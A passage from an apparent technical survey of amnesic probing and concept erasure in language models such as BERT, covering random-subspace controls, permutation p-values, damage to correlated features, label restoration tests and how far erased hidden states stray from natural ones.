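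Accuracy also tends to rise as more directions are kept, whatever they are, so a mnestic result means little without a comparison to random selections of the same size. Accuracy with these random selections was erratic. Keeping three random dimensions could match the full model's accuracy or fall far below it. The classifier picks the highest score however small the margin, so a few dimensions are enough if the hidden states happen to differ along them in a way that gives the correct class the highest score, but another draw of three may reverse the order of the scores.

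The researchers conclude that a single random baseline can mislead, and recommend comparing with several random selections. They don't report how many selections they used for their own curves.

### What this means for BERT's phrase boundaries

Removing a few dozen random directions has almost no effect on BERT either, so the random control can't show whether the phrase-boundary experiment would have detected a property that BERT uses.

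It is useful to compare a null result with an erasure of similar size that is known to have an effect. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased coarse part of speech by mean projection, removing only 12 directions lowered BERT's accuracy by 7 points, so removing a small subspace can have a visible effect at this layer. This is better evidence than the random control that BERT's output layer is unlikely to rely heavily on linearly readable phrase boundaries when the word is visible.

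Earlier layers may use phrase boundaries, as Elazar and colleagues suggested. The output layer scores about 30,000 words, so it might also use boundary information that a two-class linear probe misses, as in the example with three outputs. Or the effect may be too small to distinguish from chance. How large an effect must be to be distinguishable depends on how much the results vary.

### How many random subspaces to draw

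When an erasure does lower accuracy more than random removal, the difference could still be an accident of which random subspace the researchers drew. They can check this by treating the control as a distribution:

1. Draw *R* random subspaces independently, each matching the erasure in whatever respect the control is meant to match.
2. Remove each one from the original hidden states and measure the damage.
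3. Count the number of draws, *b*, that do at least as much damage as the erasure.
4. Calculate the p-value, *p* = (*b* + 1)/(*R* + 1).

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the concept subspace were another random draw. It would then be equally likely to take any of the *R* + 1 ranks by damage, so its chance of being in the top *b* + 1 would be (*b* + 1)/(*R* + 1).

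*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that results look stronger than they are when the p-value is *b*/*R*, the share of random draws that did as much damage as the erasure. If no draw matches the erasure, *b*/*R* is zero, although no finite number of draws can show that a match is impossible. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, using *b*/*R* would produce a false positive 9.5 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

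| Random draws (*R*) | Draws with at least as much damage (*b*) | *b*/*R* | (*b* + 1)/(*R* + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 250 | 11 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| 250 | 12 | 0.048 | 0.052 |

With 19 random draws, the erasure reaches p ≤ 0.05 only if it does more damage than all of them. With 250, it can still reach that threshold if 11 draws do at least as much damage.

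Adding random draws can make a test less likely to detect a real difference. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the number of draws, *R*, so that (*R* + 1) times the threshold is a whole number. Draw counts of 19, 39 and 99 all meet this condition for a threshold of 0.05. A single match raises the p-value above 0.05 with either 19 or 38 draws, but 38 draws give twice as many chances for a match, so the test detects a real difference less often. The loss from each additional draw shrinks as *R* grows.

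Testing several properties requires more draws. With six properties, as in the original BERT study, a simple correction multiplies each p-value by six. The smallest possible corrected p-value with 19 draws is then 0.30, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 119 draws.

A single random draw can't give a p-value below 0.5. This limit applies to the BERT comparisons, which give one figure per condition, and to Nadaf's persona-subspace control. Such comparisons can still be convincing if results vary much less between random draws than between erasure and control. This is plausible for mean projection and LEACE on BERT, because pairs of controls of the same size gave nearly equal accuracies. Belrose and colleagues drew fresh subspaces for each minibatch, which doesn't show how much results would vary between whole runs with different subspaces.

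A low p-value is also unreliable if the control is flawed. Drawing 250 random subspaces doesn't help if they all remove much less of the hidden state than the erasure does.

### How far single draws can mislead

Recent work on attention heads, the units in each layer that pass information between tokens, shows how much results can vary between random draws. Researchers switch off the heads they think a task depends on, then switch off the same number of random heads in the same layers as a control. The amount of variation may differ for random subspaces, but the statistical problem is the same.

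Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested whether models can continue a pattern by repeating a token that appeared earlier. Pythia 1B did so correctly 4.05 percent of the time. After Xu switched off one random set of heads, accuracy rose to 36.05 percent. Eight further sets averaged 8.02 percent, ranging from 0.65 to 28.30. In OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, accuracy stayed close to the original 1.00 percent for all eight sets, ranging from 0.75 to 1.95.

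Xu recommends at least five draws when the control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. A companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), includes a case where one draw with a small effect was misleading. Pythia 1B had to continue sequences such as days of the week. Switching off five selected heads lowered accuracy by 38 points, about eleven times the 3.4-point drop from a single random set. But ten random sets lowered accuracy by 21 points on average, and the worst lowered it by 73. Because at least one random set did more damage than the selected heads, the p-value is at least 2/11, or about 0.18.

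The spread of scores across random sets also depends on what the researchers measure. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied heads that attend to images. When they forced sets of heads to attend to a particular part of an image, scores for the effect on the answer ranged from −0.34 to 0.84 across random sets, a range that included the scores of all 12 selected sets. When they blocked the heads from attending to the image, the random sets scored close to zero, and two selected sets did more damage than any of the 250 random sets drawn for each.

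### Subspaces, erasure fits and test sentences

Redrawing the random subspace captures only one source of variation. The erasure can also vary, as it did with INLP in the two BERT studies. Ranking one erasure against many random subspaces shows whether that erasure is unusual, but not whether another run of INLP would give the same result. To test that, researchers have to refit the eraser with different starting weights and different training text, and draw new random subspaces to match each fit. Mean projection and LEACE have no random starting weights, so for them only the training text needs to vary.

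Kadir and Sonntag ran a similar check by selecting heads separately on two halves of their data. The two selections shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads, so the selection was stable even though the random controls varied widely.

The choice of test sentences adds a third kind of variation. With about 47,000 tokens, as in the re-run on BERT, an accuracy of 94 percent has a standard error of about 0.11 points if the tokens are treated as independent. The true standard error is probably larger because tokens from the same sentence are related, and resampling whole sentences would estimate it better. Computing the difference between erasure and control on the same sentences also helps, because it cancels out the effect of sentences that are hard for the model in both conditions.

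A larger test set reduces only this third kind of variation. If accuracy varies by 5 points from one random subspace to the next, testing a single subspace on a million tokens gives a very precise result for that subspace but little information about the others. Averaging over hundreds of subspaces reduces the uncertainty about their mean but doesn't narrow the range of individual results. The p-value depends on that range because it compares the erasure with individual subspaces, not with their average.

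## Damage to correlated properties, which random directions cannot reveal

If erasing a concept also removes a correlated feature that random removal leaves intact, the resulting loss looks like an effect of the concept. Drawing more random subspaces can't show which property's removal caused the loss.

### How erasure reaches a second feature

Suppose that one of the 768 numbers in a hidden state is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and another is 1 for frequent words and −1 for rare ones. Nouns and verbs are equally common, but seven in eight nouns are frequent and seven in eight verbs are rare. The output layer uses only the second number, so it doesn't use part of speech.

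INLP's first probe finds the first number, which separates nouns from verbs perfectly, and INLP projects it out. A new probe still predicts part of speech from frequency correctly seven times in eight, so INLP runs a second round. That round sets the second number, which is the output layer's only input, to zero too.

Mean projection and LEACE remove one direction instead of two, but they also change the second number.

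| Word | Share of words | Original | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent noun | 7/16 | (1, 1) | (−0.12, 0.16) | (0, 0.25) |
| Rare noun | 1/16 | (1, −1) | (0.84, −1.12) | (0, −1.75) |
| Frequent verb | 1/16 | (−1, 1) | (−0.84, 1.12) | (0, 1.75) |
| Rare verb | 7/16 | (−1, −1) | (0.12, −0.16) | (0, −0.25) |

For seven eighths of the words, the frequency signal shrinks to a quarter of its size or less. A better linear eraser wouldn't avoid this, because any method that blocks linear probes has to change the second number. Otherwise, a probe could predict part of speech from it.

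Removing one random direction removes only 0.13 percent of the squared length along the frequency axis on average. Removing 264, as in the control for INLP and coarse part of speech, removes about a third, but it also removes about the same share of every other feature. In this example, erasing part of speech would do more damage than removing the same number of random directions, so part of speech would pass the test even though the model never uses it. Passing the test therefore shows that the removed directions matter, but not that the model uses the property being tested.

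Erasure can also damage a second feature that is uncorrelated with the concept in the data, if the model stores the two along overlapping directions. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), if the cosine of the angle between the two directions is *ρ*, projecting out one leaves 1 − *ρ*² of the other's squared length, which is 64 percent when *ρ* is 0.6. Random directions rarely overlap with a given feature this much. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) notes that in 2,048 dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to it.

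An oblique projection can remove one direction and leave another unchanged, but it lengthens some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the cosine between the two directions. This lower bound is 1.25 when *ρ* is 0.6 and about 7 when *ρ* is 0.99. The researcher also has to know which other feature to protect.

### Erasing a concept from models that never used it

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can lean on other features even when it doesn't need them. Their theorem on nullspace projection concerns two-class properties and makes three main assumptions:

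- The hidden state splits cleanly into concept features and task features.
- The concept features alone allow a linear probe to predict the concept perfectly.
- Take the best probe that uses only concept features, and the training examples closest to its boundary. For these examples, the task features also separate the two classes of the concept.

The probe in the theorem maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples, as a support vector machine does. Suppose that, using the concept feature alone, the nearest examples lie at distance 1, and that their task feature has a value of 0.5 towards the correct side. A probe with weights of 0.8 on the concept feature and 0.6 on the task feature places them at 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, which increases the margin from 1 to 1.1. Other examples may have a task feature that points towards the wrong side, but they start further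 from the boundary. One that starts at distance 2 ends up at 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3, still outside the wider margin, so the probe uses the task feature even though it gains no accuracy from it.

By the theorem, INLP's first projection then damages the task features, and later projections can't repair them. The first projection usually mixes the two kinds of feature. LEACE also mixes them in the table above, where the second number is 0.25 for a frequent noun and 1.75 for a frequent verb. An output layer that had ignored part of speech now responds to it. Each further round of INLP shortens the hidden states as long as the probe finds a new direction in which they still have some length, so enough rounds can destroy all the information.

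The third assumption, the restrictive one, fails in the noun and verb example because rare nouns lie as close to the boundary as frequent ones. In that example, INLP's first probe does not pick up word frequency, and the damage occurs in the second round.

Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments that don't depend on these assumptions. They used three real datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Concept to erase |
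|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words in the second sentence |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, estimated from wording and location |

They first trained a RoBERTa classifier for each task on examples that all had the same value of the concept. For MultiNLI, they left out every pair with a negation word, so the classifier couldn't learn to rely on negation. Then they froze the classifier and used INLP to erase the concept. They varied how often the task and concept labels agreed in the INLP data, from 50 percent (no correlation) upwards. Since the classifier didn't use the concept, erasing it should have made no difference.

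On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance (50 percent) at every level of correlation above zero, but it did not collapse without correlation. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60 percent.

The probe's accuracy before the first projection explains the pattern. With uncorrelated data, the probe predicted the concept no better than chance, so INLP had nothing to remove. Its accuracy rose in proportion to the correlation. This means the probe was predicting the concept from the task features, which INLP then removed.

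Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that these classifiers use the concept. They compared accuracy before and after INLP without a random-direction control, but that control would probably not have prevented the mistake. INLP ran for about 19 rounds on a two-class concept, so it removed at most about 40 of the 768 dimensions. Removing that many random directions barely affected BERT in the re-run by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues.

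Stopping INLP early can make a classifier depend on the concept. In a fourth dataset, which was artificial, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. The classifier did not use length at first. When the number-word and length labels agreed 80 percent of the time, its accuracy first dropped around the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

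### When the task itself determines the concept

In BERT's word prediction, the task label (the correct word) and the concept (its part of speech) are correlated about as strongly as they can be. If the correct word is "the", its part of speech is determiner. Some words can be nouns or verbs, but most words have only one likely part of speech.

At the final layer, mean projection and LEACE make the average hidden state the same for every part of speech. Because the output layer is linear, each word's average score also becomes the same for every part of speech. After the erasure, "the" scores no higher on average where a determiner belongs than where a noun does. Any model that predicted "the" in the right places will normally get worse, however it arrived at its predictions. The erasure would also tend to make the model predict nouns and verbs in place of determiners, as BERT did.

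The argument applies to any label that the word determines, such as whether its first letter is in the first half of the alphabet. Few people would say that BERT uses such a label to predict words. Elazar and colleagues found that erasing arbitrary word labels did more damage than removing random directions, which fits this account.

If erasing part of speech at the final layer lowers accuracy more than the random-direction control does, then the output depends on information that separates parts of speech. This result doesn't establish that BERT first computes the part of speech and then uses it to choose a word. Erasure at an earlier layer is less open to this objection, because the later layers do more than add up the numbers in the hidden state.

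### Giving the erased label back

Elazar and colleagues added a second control for correlated properties, the gold-label restoration test. They reasoned that if erasure removed only part-of-speech information, supplying the correct part of speech should repair the damage.

1. Erase the property from BERT's final hidden states.
2. Create a vector of 32 random numbers for each value of the property, such as one for nouns and one for verbs.
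3. Append the vector for the correct label to each erased hidden state, which then has 800 numbers instead of 768.
4. Extend the output layer with random weights for the 32 new numbers.
5. Train the label vectors and the output layer until performance stops improving, with the rest of BERT frozen.
6. Compare word-prediction accuracy with the original accuracy.

If accuracy recovers, Elazar and colleagues conclude that losing the property is enough to explain the damage. If it doesn't, the erasure removed something more. They concede that even if accuracy fully recovers, the erasure may have removed unrelated properties whose loss the model can make up for by using the label. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the test with all three erasure methods.

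| Accuracy after restoration (%) | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible words (originally 94.12)** | | | |
| INLP, 2021 | 73.78 | 92.68 | 97.26 |
| INLP, 2025 | 87.06 | 92.23 | 96.56 |
| Mean projection, 2025 | 96.75 | 96.81 | 96.80 |
| LEACE, 2025 | 96.58 | 96.83 | 96.79 |
| **Masked words (originally 56.98)** | | | |
| INLP, 2021 | 20.46 | 59.51 | 66.49 |
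| INLP, 2025 | 61.95 | 63.97 | 64.63 |
| Mean projection, 2025 | 64.72 | 66.95 | 65.09 |
| LEACE, 2025 | 64.41 | 66.80 | 64.78 |

With the words visible, INLP fails the test for dependency labels in both studies and narrowly fails it for fine-grained part of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take the higher scores for mean projection and LEACE as confirmation that these methods remove the target information more precisely.

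Most of the restored accuracies are higher than BERT's accuracy before any erasure. Restoring the erased property can't explain accuracy above the original, so the labels and the retraining must also help in some other way. Elazar and colleagues checked this by appending the labels to intact hidden states and retraining, which raised accuracy 3 to 4 points above the original. A full recovery with visible words should therefore reach about 97 or 98 percent, rather than the original 94. Mean projection and LEACE fall 0.3 to 1.5 points short of that, if the labels help as much in the 2025 set-up. INLP falls short by about 5 points for fine part of speech, and for dependency labels by about 24 points in the original study and 10 or 11 in the re-run.

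The labels help even more when the word is masked. Probes predict coarse part of speech from masked hidden states with only 84 percent accuracy, whereas the gold label is always right, so the test gives BERT information that it didn't have before the erasure. In the 2021 dependency result, INLP had turned every hidden state into zeros, so the label was the only information left about each word. Adding it raised accuracy from 4.67 to 20.46 percent.

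Retraining also makes it hard to tell how much accuracy the labels restore. In the 2025 re-run, the researchers had to change the output layer before they could add the labels, and this change alone cut accuracy after mean projection of dependency labels from 79.49 to 0.24 percent. Accuracy rose to 96.75 percent after they retrained the layer with the labels, but much of that rise must come from the retraining itself. To isolate the effect of the labels, they would also have to retrain the layer on the erased hidden states without labels, and neither study reports doing so. With the words visible, an output layer retrained on the 700 or more remaining dimensions might recover most of the words even without the labels.

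The noun and verb example shows that even a perfect recovery can mislead. After LEACE, the second number is 0.25, −1.75, 1.75 and −0.25 for the four kinds of word. A retrained output layer that is given the correct label can add 0.75 for nouns and subtract 0.75 for verbs. This restores the original values of 1, −1, 1 and −1, so performance recovers fully even though the model never used part of speech and the whole loss came from damage to frequency. A failure to recover is more informative, because it suggests that the erasure removed more than the label can replace.

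### Measuring the damage with separate probes

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures damage to a second property directly. Its test masks the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door" and checks whether BERT gives the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. BERT did so 98.62 percent of the time.

The target property was the number of the subject, "boy", which is singular. The second property was the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys", which is plural and should not affect the verb. For each property, they trained validation probes on different sentences from those used to fit the erasure, and selected the sentences so that the two properties were independent. They then applied the probes to the altered hidden states and computed two scores between 0 and 1:

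- **Completeness** measures whether the target changed as intended. After an erasure, a validation probe should give singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each. If it gives plural a probability *p*, completeness is 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|.
- **Selectivity** measures whether the other property was spared. It is 1 minus the change in the probe's probabilities for that property, divided by the largest possible change.

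At its best setting in the final layer, INLP averaged 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity over the test sentences.

The low completeness score may not mean that the hidden states still contained the subject's number. The validation probes were not trained on erased hidden states, and Canby and colleagues suggest that they transfer badly because no real sentence has a subject without a number. The score also penalises a probe that gets no information about number from the hidden states but favours the more common answer. In the test data, 69.8 percent of subjects were singular, and a probe that always gave the singular a probability of 69.8 percent would score only 0.60. Canby and colleagues defend the target of 0.5 on the grounds that neither BERT nor the probe has been able to learn the base rate from erased hidden states.

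The selectivity score covers only one other property. An erasure could preserve information about the number of the preceding noun and still remove information about word frequency, position or anything else that the researchers didn't measure.

### Swapping the value instead of erasing it

Canby and colleagues also tested methods that change a property to its opposite. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) introduced one such method, AlterRep, which uses INLP's classifiers. It projects out their directions, then adds a component along each one toward the value the researcher wants. In the first example of projection, the probe's weights were (0.6, 0.8) and the noun (2, 1) became (0.8, −0.6). AlterRep could then subtract another 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (−0.4, −2.2) and a score of −2, on the verb side.

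Swapping a property allows a more specific prediction than erasing it. If BERT uses the subject's number, changing singular to plural should make it rank "lock" above "locks", not just make more mistakes.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| INLP (erases) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE, another linear eraser | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep (swaps) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Three nonlinear methods that swap | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 |

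In most settings, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.62 percent to nearly zero. Generic damage should push accuracy on a choice between two verb forms towards 50 percent, not zero, so this is good evidence that the directions control the verb's number. But at the final layer, the subject's number and the correct verb form are almost the same thing, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other.

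AlterRep doesn't solve the problem of correlated features, because it relies on the same classifiers as INLP. In the noun and verb example, INLP found both numbers, so using AlterRep to turn a frequent noun into a verb would reverse both, from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), and produce a rare verb.

Canby and colleagues argue that earlier criticism, including that of Kumar and colleagues, covered only linear removal and only models retrained for a task, whereas causal probing studies a model as it is. The point about retraining is only partly right. Kumar and colleagues did fine-tune their models before the erasure, but in the main experiments they kept the classifier frozen while INLP ran. When they retrained the classifier after each round, accuracy fell less, though still by more than 20 points when the labels agreed over 80 percent of the time. The theorem is about the direction a probe finds, which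 doesn't depend on retraining the model.

Kumar and colleagues tested adversarial removal, which retrains the whole network against a probe, and found that it also failed. They did not test swapping. Swapping scored much better on completeness than erasure, but none of the swapping methods was more selective than INLP, so swapping does not answer the objection about correlated features.

### Breaking the correlation before erasing

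Researchers can deal with a known correlated feature by balancing the data used to fit the erasure, as Canby and colleagues did for their validation probes. In the noun and verb example, this means sampling equal numbers of frequent and rare words from each class. The class means would then differ only in the first number, and mean projection would not remove frequency. The MultiNLI result supports this approach, because INLP did not ruin the classifier when the labels were uncorrelated.

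However, the erasure no longer blocks every linear probe on ordinary text, where frequency still predicts part of speech. According to Holstege and colleagues, earlier methods for preserving task information during erasure also lost this guarantee.

Balancing requires labels for the correlated feature. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) tries to protect other information without such labels by keeping each change within the directions that natural hidden states occupy. Neither approach can fully separate a concept from a task whose answer determines it. For example, no sample of English text contains "the" as a verb as often as a determiner, so researchers can't balance part of speech against the word BERT has to predict.

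## How far erased hidden states lie from natural ones

Avitan's method is designed to keep hidden states close to a model's natural distribution, the hidden states it produces on ordinary inputs without intervention. Training fitted BERT's weights to that distribution, so BERT's behaviour on hidden states far outside it may reveal little about how the model normally works. An erasure and its random control can leave hidden states at different distances from the natural distribution even when they remove the same number of dimensions.

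### What projection does to a cloud of hidden states

Projecting out a direction sets every hidden state's value along it to zero. If the natural values average zero, the mean hidden state stays the same; otherwise it shifts. Suppose nouns average 10.5 along a probe's direction and verbs 9.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Projection moves every word to 0, about ten standard deviations from where words normally lie. Setting them all to 10 would hide the class just as well while keeping them within the normal range.

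LEACE avoids this shift by subtracting the average hidden state *μ* before it calculates the change. Belrose and colleagues prove that the eraser with the smallest average change always preserves the mean. An orthogonal projection can preserve it too, if it computes *x* − *ww*ᵀ(*x* − *μ*) instead of *x* − *ww*ᵀ*x*. Neither the projection *Ph*(*x*) in amnesic probing nor SAL makes this correction, so some of the extra damage that SAL did to LLaMA and Pythia may come from shifting the mean. An uncorrected random control also shifts the mean, but removing *k* of *d* dimensions at random removes only *k*/*d* of the mean's squared length on average.

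Even the correct overall average can be unusual for a particular input. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied neurons that encode a language model's judgment of whether a statement is true. They used pairs of statements that differed in one fact and rescaled each neuron's values so that the statement was at +1, its partner at −1 and the midpoint at 0. A neuron's average over all statements fell near 0 on average, but for some pairs it was as far out as 5.1. For example, if a pair's values are 4 and 5 and the overall average is 3, the average lies three times as far from the midpoint as either natural value.

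A smaller change doesn't always produce a more natural hidden state either. In the earlier example with four points, the nouns lay at (1, 2) and (−1, 0) and the verbs at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). LEACE moves the noun at (1, 2) to (1, 1), where no word lies. Mean projection moves it twice as far, to (1, 0), where a verb lies. Mean projection therefore produces only natural hidden states in this example, but it gives half the words the hidden state of a word from the other class.

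### Rescaling by a normalisation layer

Transformers contain normalisation layers, which divide a vector by a measure of its size. When such a layer follows the erasure, it makes the remaining components larger than they would have been without the erasure. For example, the hidden state (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). If we first set the 3 to zero, the length falls to 4 and dividing gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1 instead of 0.8, although the erasure changed only the first.

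Normalising a vector after removing a share *s* of its squared length scales the surviving components by 1/√(1 − *s*). For masked dependency labels in BERT, mean projection removed about 34 percent of the squared length and its random control removed 5 percent. Immediate normalisation would enlarge the remaining components by 23 percent after mean projection and 3 percent after the control. Real layers often add other vectors before they normalise, which changes these figures.

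The enlargement from normalisation can hide damage. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) switched off attention heads and found that the divisor in later normalisation layers shrank, which amplified the scores the rest of the model gave to the correct word. The model recovered part of its lost performance even when they froze the output of every later component and let only the divisor change.

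Researchers can isolate this effect by recording the normalisation layers' statistics in the intact model and reusing them after the intervention. Gong, Lu and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) while looking for backup heads, which take over when the main heads for a task are missing. With the statistics frozen, their score for telling backup heads from other heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect, so rescaling had not created the signal. Ahmad and colleagues likewise attributed at most 4.5 percent of the later units' response to rescaling. Neither result is about erasure, but the same procedure would work for an erasure and its random control. In their experiments on LLaMA and Pythia, Belrose and colleagues avoided the most direct form of the problem by erasing just after the normalisation at the start of each block.

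### The gap between two clusters

Suppose the natural values along a concept direction form two equally common clusters, nouns around −3 and verbs around +3, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0, so mean projection and LEACE both move every word's value to 0 if the other components are unrelated to both the class and the value along this direction. This preserves the mean, but almost no words naturally lie near 0. The density of natural values is about 45 times as high at either cluster centre (0.1995) as at 0 (0.0044).

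The Mahalanobis distance, a common measure of how unusual a point is, does not reflect how empty the region between the two clusters is. It divides a point's distance from the mean by the standard deviation in that direction. The cluster centres lie 3 units either side of the mean, so pooling the clusters gives a variance of 1 + 3² = 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16. The centres then have a distance of 3/3.16 = 0.95, and the near-empty middle has a distance of 0, the most typical value possible.

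Suppose the hidden states have 768 dimensions and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the concept direction, so the two cluster centres typically lie only about 0.1 from zero along it, and the natural values form a single peak at 0. Removing the random direction therefore sets a component to its most common value, whereas erasing the concept sets one to a rare value. Even removing 264 random dimensions would only reduce the distance between the cluster centres from 6 to about 4.9.

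Matching the share of squared length removed, as well as the rank, doesn't solve this. Erasing a control direction whose values form a single hump around 0 with a variance of 10 would remove as much squared length as erasing the concept direction, but 0 would still be the control direction's most common value.

The problem is most serious for the concepts that probes read most reliably, since other concepts may leave no such gap. With clusters at −3 and +3, a linear probe can classify 99.9 percent of words correctly. If the clusters lay at −1 and +1, the best cut-off would classify 84 percent correctly, and the two humps would merge, making 0 the most common value.

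### A noun without a number

Canby and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of inputs. When they change the subject of "the boy with the keys" from singular to plural, the intended hidden state corresponds to a sentence about "boys". Erasing the number leaves no corresponding sentence to compare with, because English has no nouns without grammatical number. They use this to explain INLP's low completeness score.

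The probe read the subject's number from BERT's final hidden states with 99.4 percent accuracy. If singular and plural states formed two equal bell-shaped clusters, this accuracy would mean that states are about 12 times less dense at the midpoint between the clusters than at their centres. The estimate is rough because the probe was nonlinear and most subjects were singular. AlterRep's perfect completeness score for swapping the number doesn't prove that the hidden states it produces are natural, because a probe can assign just as much confidence to a point far beyond the plural cluster as to one inside it.

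A good reply to the argument from missing inputs is that a model often has to work with incomplete information, and its hidden states may then lie between the clusters. When a masked verb follows "the sheep near the gate", nothing shows whether there is one sheep or several. An erased state for "the boy near the gate" might resemble BERT's natural state for the sheep phrase.

Researchers could test this by collecting hidden states from many ambiguous sentences and matching them with unambiguous ones. Three findings would support the reply:

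- Along the erased direction, the ambiguous states lie near the value that the erasure assigns.
- The erased states lie no further from the ambiguous states than these lie from one another.
- The model divides its probability between "sees" and "see" in a similar way for both.

The test could also fail if BERT assigns each ambiguous noun to one of the two clusters, leaving the middle empty, or if it represents uncertainty along a separate direction. In the second case, the erased states would lie between the clusters but lack the signal that normally accompanies uncertainty.

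The average of natural hidden states may not always be natural itself. For example, if natural states lie on a ring, their average lies in the hole. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) changed hidden states gradually, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted to natural states. The straight paths produced outputs far from natural ones, while the curved paths produced outputs closer to them.

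An erased feature is also different from an absent one. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applied LEACE only to a disease-detection task, on the grounds that a patient can naturally lack a symptom. But LEACE doesn't turn "has a fever" into "has no fever". If these two states form clusters like those in the noun and verb example above, LEACE moves both to 0, which may be as unnatural for fever as for grammatical number.

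### What each distance measure misses

Researchers have used several measures to compare altered hidden states with natural ones.

| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Cosine | Angle between a hidden state before and after the change |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the natural mean, scaled by the natural covariance |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance to the closest natural state, or the average over several |
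| Local principal components | Distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states |
| Earth mover's distance | Smallest average distance that points must travel to turn one cloud into the other |

Cosines, including those published for BERT, measure how much a hidden state's direction changed, but not whether the new state resembles natural ones. For example, moving a word's hidden state from one cluster to the other changes it more than moving it into the gap between them, yet the result may be an ordinary hidden state.

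High cosines can also be misleading. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked its interventions on Google's Gemma 3 and found cosines above 0.99 with the original states. But 90 percent of the cosines between natural states at the same position in different trials lay between 0.997 and 1.000, so a cosine of 0.99 would be unusually low. The cosine didn't predict behaviour either. It was 0.999 at two neighbouring positions, but replacing the hidden state recovered 24.3 percent of the model's confidence at one and none at the other.

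The pooled Mahalanobis distance is especially unsuitable for LEACE because, by this measure, LEACE never makes a hidden state less typical, even when it moves the state into a gap between clusters. Whitening turns this distance into ordinary distance from the mean, and LEACE is an orthogonal projection in the whitened space, so it cannot increase that distance. Using a separate mean and covariance for each class would reveal the gap in the two-cluster example, because 0 lies three standard deviations from both centres.

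Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't assume that natural states form any particular shape, but variation in the other dimensions can hide the gap. In the 768-dimensional clusters described earlier, two natural states from the same cluster are typically 39.2 apart, while an erased state and a natural one are typically 39.3 apart. This difference is much smaller than the ordinary variation between pairs. It may be easier to see in real hidden states, which vary mainly along fewer directions. Measuring distance only within the removed subspace would also help. For a two-class concept, a histogram of natural values along the erased direction shows how common the value assigned by erasure is among natural states.

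Local principal components can also miss the gap between clusters. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, fit the local surface to 30 neighbours and keep enough directions to explain 95 percent of their variance. If the neighbours come from both clusters, the fitted surface probably includes the line between them, so a point in the gap would lie on the surface. Avitan notes that such local estimates get worse where natural states are sparse, as they are in a gap.

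Avitan's experiments offer indirect evidence that following the local surface protects other information. They covered 39 combinations of language model and concept, with a limit of one point on how much probe accuracy a second concept could lose. The surface-following method stayed within this limit in 33 cases, compared with 20 for a version that took steps of similar average size in any direction. Only the surface-following method adapted its step size to each hidden state, so the choice of direction may not explain the whole difference.

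The earth mover's distance detects the gap in the one-dimensional example, where natural values lie about 3 from 0 on average. But it doesn't depend on which hidden state belongs to which word. If an intervention swapped the hidden states of nouns and verbs, the sets of states before and after could be identical and the distance zero. A few extremely unnatural states may also barely affect the average.

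None of these numbers means much on its own, because two samples of natural states also differ. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) deals with this by scoring natural states too, using their average distance to several neighbours. It then sets the threshold so that only a chosen fraction of natural states would count as unnatural. For amnesic probing, the comparison also has to include the random control:

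1. Collect two samples of natural hidden states from different texts and measure how far the second lies from the first.
2. Erase the concept from the second sample and measure its distance from the first again.
3. Remove random subspaces from the original second sample, one at a time, and measure the distance for each.

If the erased states lie much further from natural ones than the randomly projected states do, the control has not accounted for the effect of unnatural hidden states. Liu and Chen point out that a large distance can reflect harmless as well as harmful changes, so it doesn't prove that this effect is substantial.

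### Measurements for other interventions

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares natural hidden states with those altered by three common intervention methods, none of which is erasure.

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between two average hidden states. They tested it on Llama 3 8B with 100 contexts and four token positions, and averaged the distance over all layers.
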